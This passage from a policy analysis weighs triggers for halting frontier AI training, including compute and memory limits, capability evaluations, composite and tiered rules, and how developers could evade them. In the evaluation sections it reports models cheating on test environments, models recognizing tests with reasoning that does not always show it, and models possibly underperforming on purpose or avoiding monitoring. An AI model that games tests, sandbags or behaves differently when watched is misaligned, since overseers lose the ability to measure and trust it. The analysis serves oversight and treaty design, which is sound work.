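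The estimates differ so much because METR has few long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.7 and all 31 long tasks take exactly eight hours. A model with an 11.3-hour horizon would complete 56% of them, one with a 71-hour horizon 82%, and one with a 270-hour horizon 92%. The model with the 270-hour horizon would thus complete only about three more tasks than the one with the 71-hour horizon.

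Neither extreme in scoring cheating suits a halt very well. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, even though finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill. Scored this way, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, a model can pass by finding the answer without being able to do the work, which would cause false alarms.

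METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This approach is reasonable for an assessment, but it would defeat the purpose of a fixed trigger, because experts would have to judge during the dispute whether the trigger had been met, relying partly on the developer's data.

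### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is the set of puzzle games on which OpenAI's staff had found their model's score too low. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games.

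In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results from two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and with it the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long records, much as OpenAI's own products do. ARC Prize tested each harness at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts.

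| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A halt triggered at any score between 62.7% and 96.7% would have stopped Astra under one harness and let it continue under the other, whatever the reasoning effort. A limit of 50% on the Standard harness would have stopped the model only at the top three reasoning-effort settings. The more favorable harness cost less to run, at about $19,000 for its best result compared with $26,000 for the other's.

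OpenAI cited Astra's 99.9% score at launch. Under a halt, it would presumably have cited the 62.7% score, which is just as genuine. Even people with nothing to gain compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison, which TNW itself had published, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

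A treaty could name one harness in advance, but it isn't obvious which. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. What a model can do at its best matters more for a halt, which favors the adapter, but using it would let the company being tested design part of the test.

The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that a score may give little warning. On the official setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. If states had set a limit of 50%, the last model before the breach would have scored less than a sixth of that limit.

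Astra scores 99.9%, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger successor. Similarly, METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A capability limit doesn't loosen as training gets cheaper, but the test it relies on can become obsolete within months. The parties would then have to agree on a replacement, and each would know how its own models were likely to do on the candidate tests.

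### How much ability does a test miss?

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, for example by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, cites work by METR in which elicitation affected results on certain multi-step tasks much more than the model version did.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into training compute. Their measure is

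compute-equivalent gain = C'/C,

where C is the compute that went into the model, and C' is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. A summary on Epoch AI's website gives the range as 5 to 20 times more compute for less than 1% of the cost.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per use |
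|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Extra training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

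If testers left out improvements of this size, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might later perform like one trained with 5 x 10^25 or 2 x 10^26. Davidson and colleagues stress that the improvements are cheap enough for a wide range of actors to make, so a model could pass a test that nobody had manipulated and then become much more capable in someone else's hands.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single one of these estimates. Most of the gains apply to one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help with everything. They also found it unclear how much the techniques add up to in combination. Developers have since adopted several of the techniques as routine, so a 2026 model probably has less left to gain from those. But the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a good deal can still be left out by accident.

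Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of ability that seems dangerous. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, so a buffer of 5 to 20 times in effective compute corresponds to roughly 8 to 14 months of progress. States would have to accept a halt that much earlier than the test results seemed to justify, which is a lot to ask of a government that believes it is ahead.

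A treaty could instead require testers to make a specified effort, and some companies already promise one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that commits to extra training, better instructions and whatever tools maximize performance, in proportion to the resources that attackers might have. The reviewers gave this part of the framework a score of 75%, but wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much compute it would use for the extra training. An inspector would need the same figures to judge whether the testers had made a serious effort.

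### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, reported on one experimental training run that used reinforcement learning to improve a model's abilities and included no safety training. During the run, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, rose from 2% to 20.6%.

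In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI explained that the measure rose only on tests of behavior and stayed at zero on tests of capability. The famous figure is therefore weaker evidence against a capability trigger than it first seems. However, the broader habit of reasoning about how an answer would be graded became more common on both kinds of test. METR also noted that Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment, which could plausibly have led to the cheating that made its time horizon so hard to estimate.

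Newer models still recognize tests, and their written reasoning doesn't always reveal it. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made significantly more written remarks about being tested than earlier models did. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that researchers analyzed the internal activity of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavior tests.

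These percentages aren't comparable, because they come from different models, tests and methods of detection. They also don't measure how much awareness changes a capability score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment results, and warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Results arrive after training has begun

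Nobody can test a model before it exists, and Heim and Koessler say capability forecasts are probably still very unreliable, since forecasters disagree a lot. An evaluation can therefore only stop a run partway through or prevent the next one.

Testers can reduce the delay by examining checkpoints during training. Suppose the 90-day example run reaches a forbidden level of ability on day 36, at 4 x 10^25 FLOP, and a thorough evaluation takes four weeks. If training continues during the evaluation, the run will have used about 7.1 x 10^25 FLOP by the time the result arrives, almost 80% more than when the model crossed the limit. Pausing for the test avoids this, but 32,000 chips then aren't training the model while their rental costs about $1.5 million a day. Over four weeks that is $43 million, almost a third of the cost of the whole run.

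Running a quick automated test every few days, and a thorough one only after a suspicious result, would take less work. But it would also be easier to avoid the thorough test by scoring low, since quick tests involve the least elicitation. Testing also has to continue after the main run, because three weeks of reinforcement learning at that stage improved Mistral Large 4 considerably. A schedule based on compute might not have required a single test in that time.

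### Who runs the test?

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of current outside testing. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model, to a version without its usual restrictions, and to the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied setup instructions and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Further training is one of the main ways to bring out a model's hidden ability, but METR doesn't list any means of doing it.

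METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would look only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on unpublished information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A rival state would be unlikely to accept an evaluation as grounds for a halt if the developer could block its publication.

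Some measures of capability don't involve an outside tester. In September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index comes close to measuring what many people worry about most, an AI that speeds up the development of its successors, and it is based on real work instead of test questions that become less useful over time.

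The index would be very easy to dispute as a trigger. Anthropic decides what counts as leading a piece of work, and it used its own models to make the ratings. If raters reclassified half of the work Claude leads as work it assists with, the index would fall from 26% to 13% without any change in the laboratory. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings because the records are confidential. Anthropic also judges its models, including Claude Opus 5, against its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI. An outside panel could check such ratings by grading a random sample of the same tasks, though it would see a lot of unpublished research.

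Companies sometimes report worrying results from evaluations of their own models. OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own safety framework, and it tightened its security in response. But it still released the model the same month. Reporting a result that would end the project would be a much harder test of a company's honesty.

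### What would make evaluations harder to manipulate?

Giving outside testers full access would do the most to make capability evaluations trustworthy. Testers would need the unrestricted model, the tools and settings the developer uses, permission to train the model further, and access to checkpoints and to models the developer never plans to release. This would largely remove the developer's control over how hard anyone looks for a dangerous ability. METR argues that ordinary tests before release can't settle some questions, such as whether a model has learned to avoid its developer's monitoring, and that answering them requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

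The main drawback is the loss of secrecy. Heim and Koessler warn that even publishing capability results could reveal a company's algorithmic progress, and full access reveals far more. If states were checking each other, the testers might work on a trusted cluster inside the developer's building, like the one Baker and colleagues suggest for re-running samples of training, and take out only the verdict. An evaluation would be harder to confine in this way than a re-run, because good elicitation depends on people trying things and reacting to what the model does, which would inevitably teach them about it.

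Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training a model on the answers to inflate its scores, and makes it harder to prepare a model to do well or badly on particular questions. But secrecy doesn't help when a model does badly on every question. The questions also stop being secret once a tester sends them to a model on the developer's servers, so a treaty would need either a steady supply of new questions or testers with their own copy of the model.

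Comparing results across many tests might help more. OpenAI's staff doubted the ARC-AGI-3 score because a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could barely play simple puzzle games. An inspector could likewise look more closely at any implausibly low score. This works best when a developer understates only some abilities.

Penalties for false reports would discourage dishonesty, but inspectors would have to distinguish lies from mistakes. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the tests incorrectly, and few people would want to punish that. Penalties would probably work better if they covered false statements about facts that inspectors can check, such as which version of the model the developer tested, which settings it used, and whether it left out any results. A developer could still run a weak test and describe it accurately,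 so the rules would also have to set a minimum standard for the test.

Little of this is in place. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models above its compute threshold. METR tests some models by agreement with their developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before its staff can use them widely, and it paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards. Of these arrangements, OpenAI's is the closest to a trigger, but the company can change it without anyone else's approval.

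## Does combining several indicators make a trigger harder to evade?

Each of the six indicators has a weakness that is easy to exploit. A developer can use fewer chips by training more slowly, or get a lower test score by testing carelessly. A composite trigger, which combines several indicators in one rule, might compensate for these weaknesses, because a method that defeats one indicator may leave another over its limit. Whether it does depends mostly on how the rule combines the indicators.

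### What the evader has to hold down

Suppose, using invented figures, that staying under a compute limit would cost a developer $1 billion, staying under a size limit $200 million, and staying under a limit on test scores $10 million.

An any-one rule halts training when any of the three indicators passes its limit, so a developer evading it has to keep all three below their limits. That costs at least $1 billion, the price of suppressing the most expensive indicator alone, and at most about $1.21 billion, if each indicator needs a separate effort.

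An all-must-fire rule halts training only when every indicator is over its limit, so the developer can evade it by suppressing only the cheapest one, for $10 million. Adding an indicator to such a rule can never make it harder to evade, and makes it easier if the new indicator is the cheapest to suppress.

Under a two-out-of-three rule, the developer has to suppress two indicators and will choose the two cheapest, which costs $200 million to $210 million. In general, if a rule fires when k of n indicators pass their limits, the developer has to suppress n - k + 1 indicators.

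A weighted score adds the indicators together, usually after dividing each by its own limit, and the trigger fires when the total passes 1. With three equal weights, a developer could use 80% more compute than the limit if its model's size was 90% of the limit and its test score 20%, because (1.8 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.97. A careless test that gave a low score would therefore let the developer use much more compute.

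Giving more weight to indicators that are hard to manipulate reduces this problem. Björkegren and colleagues assumed in their study of phone users that the cost of changing a behavior is ½c times the square of the change. Under the same assumption, the cheapest way to lower a weighted score by an amount D costs

D² / (2 x sum of w²/c),

where w is the weight on each indicator and c is how hard it is to change. If one indicator is ten times harder to change than another, equal weights give a cost of about 1.8D². Weights in proportion to c, so that the harder indicator gets ten elevenths of the total, give 5.5D², about three times as much. But a score that puts ten elevenths of its weight on compute is almost a plain compute limit, and better algorithms will erode it almost as fast.

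### More detection, more false alarms

An any-one rule also fires more often on honest developers. Suppose three indicators each catch 60% of violations and falsely flag 5% of honest sites, and their errors are independent, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. The any-one rule misses a violation only when all three indicators miss it, so it catches 1 - 0.4³ = 93.6% of violations. Its false alarm rate is 1 - 0.95³ = 14.3%. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to the earlier example of 200 large data centers, two of which break the limit.

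| Rule | Violations caught | False alarms | Violators flagged, of 2 | Honest sites flagged, of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 60% | 5% | 1.2 | 9.9 |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 14.3% | 1.9 | 28 |
| Two of three | 64.8% | 0.7% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.01% | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The two-out-of-three rule catches slightly more violations than a single indicator and gives about a seventh as many false alarms. It catches more violations only if each indicator catches more than half of them. If each caught 40%, the rule would catch 35%.

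A rule that requires every indicator to fire almost never stops an honest developer, but its 21.6% chance of detection is below the 25% needed to deter the developer in the earlier example.

These comparisons are a little unfair, because the parties could adjust the limits to suit the rule, raising them for an any-one rule to reduce false alarms and lowering them for an all-must-fire rule. If the readings for honest and dishonest sites follow bell curves of equal width, and the parties set the limits so that every rule gives 5% false alarms, the any-one rule catches about 80% of violations, the all-must-fire rule 83% and the two-out-of-three rule 88%. All three catch more than a single indicator, which catches 60%, and they differ little from one another. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on how an evader would respond, and the all-must-fire rule is by far the easiest to evade.

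### One hidden site defeats four indicators

Compute, chips, power and spending are linked because all four follow from the same hardware. Heim and Koessler note that training compute also implies the number of parameters in a well-proportioned model of a given architecture. These links help a regulator check one figure against another, but they are a drawback in a composite trigger. A developer that trains in an undeclared building keeps its chips off the registry, its electricity off the monitored meters, its spending out of the declared accounts and its operations out of the declared total.

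Evading a rule that triggers on any one of those four indicators then costs about as much as evading a single indicator, because the evader has to buy the $200 million hidden cluster only once.

Suppose that 30% of violators use a hidden site that all three indicators miss. For each indicator to still catch 60% of all violators, it must catch 0.6 / 0.7 = 85.7% of the rest.

| Rule | Caught if indicators are independent | Caught if 30% of violators hide the whole site |
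|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 69.8% |
| Two of three | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| All three | 21.6% | 44.1% |

The any-one rule loses most of its advantage, since no rule built from these indicators can catch more than 70% of violations. Ten independent indicators would catch 99.99% under an any-one rule, but ten that shared this failure would still catch only 70%. If their false alarms were independent, those ten would also flag 40% of honest sites.

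A source of evidence that works on hidden sites helps more. Adding a fourth hardware indicator of the same quality to the any-one rule would raise detection from 69.8% to 70.0%. Adding instead a whistleblower program that exposed 30% of violators, hidden or not, would raise it to 78.9%, even though the program on its own would detect only half as many violators as any one of the indicators.

The share of violators who hide would not stay at 30% either. If the rule made every other route harder, more of them would choose the hidden site, and in the extreme case the indicators would detect no violators.

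Capability evaluations fail for different reasons than hardware indicators do, such as a weak test, a poorly chosen harness or a model that underperforms on purpose. A developer that declared its cluster honestly may still get a low score, and one that understated its compute may be unable to explain a high score. Triggering a halt when either an evaluation or one hardware indicator is positive would catch 1 - 0.4² = 84% of violations, with 9.75% false alarms, provided that the developer is known and hands over its models. A secret program meets neither condition, so a hidden site also evades evaluations until someone uses or leaks the model.

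The way the parties count votes also matters. Suppose a two-out-of-three rule uses chips, power and an evaluation, and that chips and power always pass their limits together. The evaluation then never changes the result, because the two hardware indicators alone determine whether the rule fires. Counting them as a single vote would be better.

False alarms from different indicators are correlated in the same way. A large cloud company that trains no frontier models still has many chips, a high power draw and large bills. Requiring all of these to exceed their limits would do little to prevent a false alarm about it, even though there would be almost no false alarms if the indicators were independent.

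Several hardware indicators are still more useful than one against an evader that hides nothing. A run stretched out to stay under a limit on chips or power still exceeds a limit on total compute. An understated compute total may conflict with the chip count or the electricity bill. Combining hardware indicators works fairly well against redesign and misreporting, but very badly against concealment.

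### The added limit on memory

Rahman's simulation of training runs spread over many small sites gives the best estimate of what a second indicator adds. Rahman observes that every cluster-reporting limit so far, including the strictest treaty proposal's registration limit of 16 H100s, counts a cluster's computing capacity but not its memory.

An evader can fit more memory under a limit on computing capacity by choosing chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have the capacity of 15.8 H100s, just under the limit, but hold 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 gigabytes for 16 H100s. Sixteen of the newer GH200 chips, which the simulation selects for the 10^25 FLOP run, hold 2,304 gigabytes. More memory lets each site hold a larger model, and the largest dispersed runs wasted so much compute mainly because their models were small.

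Rahman proposes that a cluster should have to register if either its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Adding the memory limit shrinks the largest model that fits in an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader could overtrain a smaller model or split a larger one between sites, but either approach loses efficiency. In the simulation, the added limit raises the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about 50%, and the evader needs about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality.

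The two results appear to measure different things. Adding 50% to $31 million gives about $46 million, which at Rahman's prices buys 57 sites of 16 H100s instead of the original 34 sites. Five times as many sites would be 170 and would cost about $137 million. Presumably the 50% is the extra cost of doing the same amount of useful computation, while matching the original model's quality costs much more.

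Fifteen million dollars would not deter a developer with billions to gain. The number of sites may matter more, because each one needs people to buy, install and maintain its hardware. If each site has one potential whistleblower with a 1% yearly chance of coming forward, the additional sites raise the chance of exposure over two years from about 50% to about 97%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, they raise it from 7% to 29%. Rahman also argues that the memory limit works mainly by making evasion more complicated, and rates its effectiveness as medium against both states and other actors.

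The burden on everyone else looks small for now. According to Rahman, research workstations, ordinary cloud servers for running models, and machines that render films and graphics all fall well below the 1,280-gigabyte limit. But the limit could start to affect companies that only run models for users. Mistral Large 4 would take up about 2,100 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so any company hosting it at that precision would have to register, though the 610-gigabyte version would fit under the limit.

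The memory limit helps because memory and speed are separate properties of a chip, and a buyer limited only in speed can compensate with more memory. A limit on power would have added much less, since power rises with the computing capacity that the rule already covers. The result still depends on the simulation's extrapolations and on the chips now on the market.

### How existing rules combine indicators

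Most of the existing rules that use two indicators require both to be over their limits.

| Rule | Logic | What keeps an actor outside it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | All: over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Staying under either limit |
| California SB 53, basic duties | One indicator: over 10^26 operations | Staying under that limit |
| California SB 53, heavier duties | All: over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Staying under either limit |
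| Executive Order 14110, cluster reporting (revoked) | All: over 10^20 operations a second and links over 300 gigabits a second | Staying under either limit |
| US chip export rule of 2022 | All: processing performance and link speed | Staying under either limit |
| US chip export rule of 2023 | Any one of several tests of performance and density | Failing every test |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Any one: high-impact capabilities, or a decision by officials | Modest capabilities and no adverse decision |

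The two export rules are the clearest evidence that the logic for combining indicators matters. Nvidia only had to slow its chips' links to get around the 2022 rule, but had to give up most of their processing performance to get around the 2023 one. The change in logic explains only part of this difference, because the regulator also replaced link speed with density, which is harder to change without harming the chip.

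SB 1047 contained two rules that each applied only if a model met both a compute limit and a cost limit, according to the copy of the bill in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. The first rule covered new models. The second covered models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 x 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A fairly small fall in rental prices, from $2 to below $1.45 per chip-hour, would have exempted the example run from the first rule. Fine-tuning with 3 x 10^25 operations would cost about $41 million at $2 per chip-hour, so prices would have had to fall below 50 cents for the $10 million limit to exempt it. The second cost limit therefore had almost no effect, and a developer would have had to use less compute to evade that rule.

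SB 53 uses compute alone to decide who is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report serious safety incidents, and those above a revenue limit must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The definition of a frontier developer in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the compute limit. A halt trigger would benefit from similar wording, because a rule that counted only compute already used would not stop a run until it was almost over.

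Requiring both conditions suits laws meant to spare small companies, because it keeps the number of covered developers low. A halt aimed at determined evaders should prioritize broad coverage instead, so copying the structure of these laws along with their numbers would be a mistake.

### The EU's list of criteria

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model can meet either of two conditions to be classed as posing systemic risk, and one of them depends on human judgment. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or if the Commission, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

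Heim and Koessler list the criteria as the number of parameters, the quantity and quality of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, the model's capabilities, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. The law presumes high reach if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and calls for an "overall assessment". The law gives no weights or formula for combining the criteria, so a model could qualify with high scores on a few and low scores on the rest.

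This lets the Commission address several methods that defeat a compute limit, because it can designate a highly capable model that falls below 10^25 FLOP through distillation or reinforcement learning.

Three of the criteria, compute, parameters and the quantity of data, add little to one another because they are parts of one calculation. Capabilities and the number of users add more. Heim and Koessler recommend combining compute with evaluations to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used ones. But they would not use either for the first filter, because neither is available early enough. The number of users would be especially unhelpful for a halt, which would have to cover models that a laboratory never releases.

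The discretionary route doesn't seem to be the Commission's priority. LexisNexis' summary *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026), which draws on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but gave the systemic-risk criteria lower priority.

### Discretion as a defense

Discretion makes evasion harder because the developer no longer has a known figure to stay under. If officials may consider anything relevant, they can still rule against a developer that redesigns its project to avoid the published limits.

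Combining several indicators can also let officials judge an arrangement by its substance. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the AI Act, would treat several linked systems as one if their joint output influences a decision about a person. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* says this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system. A treaty could apply the same principle to clusters that work on one model or companies that pass a model between them. Rahman makes a comparison with banking, where customers sometimes break a payment into small amounts to avoid a reporting limit and investigators look for the pattern. An inspector could similarly ask why one buyer had set up 30 clusters that were all just below the registration limit.

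This approach gives developers less legal certainty. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and it can change the Annex XIII criteria without a new law. A developer can ask for reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons. This is tolerable when designation means safety tests and reports. If it meant a halt, the 32,000 chips in the example run would sit idle unless the developer could find other work for them. Renting them for those six months would cost about $280 million, twice the cost of the whole run.

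Discretion can also weaken a trigger. If a halt agreed between rival governments allowed exemptions like the EU's for models above the compute limit, officials would face political pressure to grant them, and each side would suspect the other of granting them too freely. It would be safer to let officials halt projects that had avoided the published limits, but not exempt any that had exceeded them. Honest developers would still face some uncertainty, and a government could abuse the power to stop a competitor, so the treaty would probably need to allow appeals to a neutral panel.

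### Secret weights

The parties might instead publish the list of indicators and keep the weights secret. An evader that doesn't know which indicators count most can't rely on suppressing only the easiest ones. Hiding the formula made participants in the study of phone users much less likely to game it.

The weights given to each indicator would be difficult to keep secret under a treaty. The inspectorate holding them would employ people from the countries it inspected, and if one government learned the weights, its developers could plan around them while the other side's could not. Evaders could also learn about the weights from past decisions, though slowly, since there are few frontier developers to observe. And an inspectorate that ordered a halt would have to give reasons that the other side could check, so the first halt would reveal at least part of the formula.

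Choosing the indicator at random would avoid some of these problems. The inspectorate could publish three indicators and their limits, collect the readings, and only then draw the one that counts, so nobody could leak the choice in advance. If the reading was accurate, an evader that suppressed two indicators and left the third over its limit would have a one-in-three chance of exposure, above the 25% needed for deterrence in the earlier example. The false alarm rate would stay at 5%, compared with 14.3% for the any-one rule. However, two developers with identical readings could get different results, and a government seems unlikely to shut down its leading AI project because of a lottery. A random draw would be easier to accept if it decided only which sites to inspect.

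Publishing the limits also lets a developer plan to stay within them and lets its rivals see that it has done so. Much of the value of an agreement between states comes from that reassurance, and a formula with secret weights provides very little of it, because nobody outside the inspectorate can calculate the result.

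## Do tiered triggers hold up better than a single limit?

All the limits in a tiered trigger can be public, which keeps the reassurance that secret weights would take away. A developer that exceeds a low first limit only has to declare its work or admit inspectors, and a halt can follow only from a closer check.

A tiered trigger halts training only if the run exceeds a first limit and a closer check then finds a problem, so a developer can evade it by defeating either one. It avoids this weakness only if the first limit is so low that staying under it would mean giving up nearly everything the developer wanted.

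### A crude filter and a careful check

Heim and Koessler propose a two-stage system for domestic regulation. Under it, training compute determines which models get scrutiny, and evaluations and risk assessments determine what their developers must do. Regulators can use the compute filter to learn which large models exist and to make companies put serious effort into understanding the risks.

The first indicator can be crude because one of its two kinds of mistake is much less serious than the other. A harmless model that exceeds the limit undergoes some tests and then carries on. Heim and Koessler would even let regulators impose precautions based on compute alone, as long as regulators can lift the precautions once they prove unnecessary. But a dangerous model that stays under the limit gets no tests, so no later step corrects the mistake. It therefore makes sense to set the first limit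 low.

The closer check keeps most of the resulting false alarms from halting honest sites. In the earlier example of 200 data centers, a check that wrongly flagged 5% of the 198 honest ones would have halted about ten of them. If inspectors examine those ten first and wrongly confirm 2% of cases, the trigger halts 0.2 honest sites on average. The parties could lower the first limit until it flagged half of all honest sites and still halt only about two, though they would have to pay for 99 inspections.

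Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute toward the filter. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, and that many companies fine-tune the same model. They wrote in 2024, before reasoning training took a large share of the compute. A halt would now also need a limit on training done after pre-training.

### A run that never enters the system

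The closer check can examine only the runs that reach it, so

chance of a halt = chance that the first stage notices the run x chance that the closer check confirms the violation.

Suppose the first stage detects 95% of forbidden runs on declared clusters but only 15% of those on hidden clusters, and the closer check confirms 80% of the violations it examines.

| Case | Noticed at the first stage | Confirmed by the closer check | Halted |
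|---|---|---|---|
| Declared cluster | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Hidden cluster | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Hidden cluster, perfect closer check | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden cluster, better search | 35% | 80% | 28% |

Deterring the developer with $6 billion to gain required a 25% chance of detection, or about 19% if inspectors caught the run early enough to stop it. The tiered trigger easily exceeds both figures on a declared cluster. On a hidden cluster, even a perfect capability evaluation would leave the chance of detection too low, while a better search would raise it enough without any improvement in the evaluation. In this example, money would do more good spent on finding hidden clusters than on improving capability evaluations, even though the evaluations are far from perfect.

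### A treaty with three training limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for a tiered halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Rahman does, and Rahman's simulation assumed the registration limit from their strict proposal. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run it.

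The table shows how long each amount of training would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster an owner could keep unregistered. The times are based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which lets an H100 do about twice as many operations per second as in the 90-day example. The last column gives the rental cost at $2 per chip-hour.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Rental cost |
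|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | Up to 7.3 days | Up to $5,600 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to two years | $5,600 to $560,000 |
| Fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Over 73 days | Over $56,000 |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Over two years | Over $560,000 |

Each limit has a different purpose. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with 10^22 FLOP harmless so far, and they want to monitor training above that level partly to learn how capable the resulting models are becoming. They set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which leaves some margin for improvements in algorithms.

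The lower limit on fine-tuning is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these models have published weights that can't be withdrawn, but a treaty could still prevent large upgrades to them. If DeepSeek's reasoning training took a fifth of V3's compute, it used about 6.6 x 10^23 FLOP, more than six times this limit.

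The registration limit for clusters makes the ban enforceable in principle, because a cluster too small to register would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one task. Splitting a run among small sites would therefore break the rules even over slow internet connections, but enforcement would still require finding the sites.

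Unlike Heim and Koessler, Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that bans ordinary runs above 10^24 FLOP whatever the evaluation results. Evaluations could lead to a pause for a run in the monitored band if the model showed worrying abilities, and they would help officials decide whether to change the limits. The treaty therefore depends less on evaluations than a pure two-stage filter does, but it also bans harmless models that a filter would let through.

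### The cost to ordinary users

People could keep using existing models, and few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university department could more easily exceed the limit, with three standard eight-chip servers in the same building. It would then have to move them to a declared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

The monitored band would affect many more people and require a lot of supervision even for small projects. By the earlier rules of thumb, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a language model with about 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Renting the chips might cost $5,600. The developer would have to provide its training code, its training data and an estimate of the compute, and use only methods from an approved list. It would also need written approval from both United States and Chinese inspectors at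 the site.

To reduce the burden, the technical body could presume approval for fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, or let developers in those fields exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. But each exemption gives developers a reason to describe a general model as a medical one, so inspectors would have to read the code and data in the cases the exemptions were meant to simplify.

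### What the low limits do to an evader

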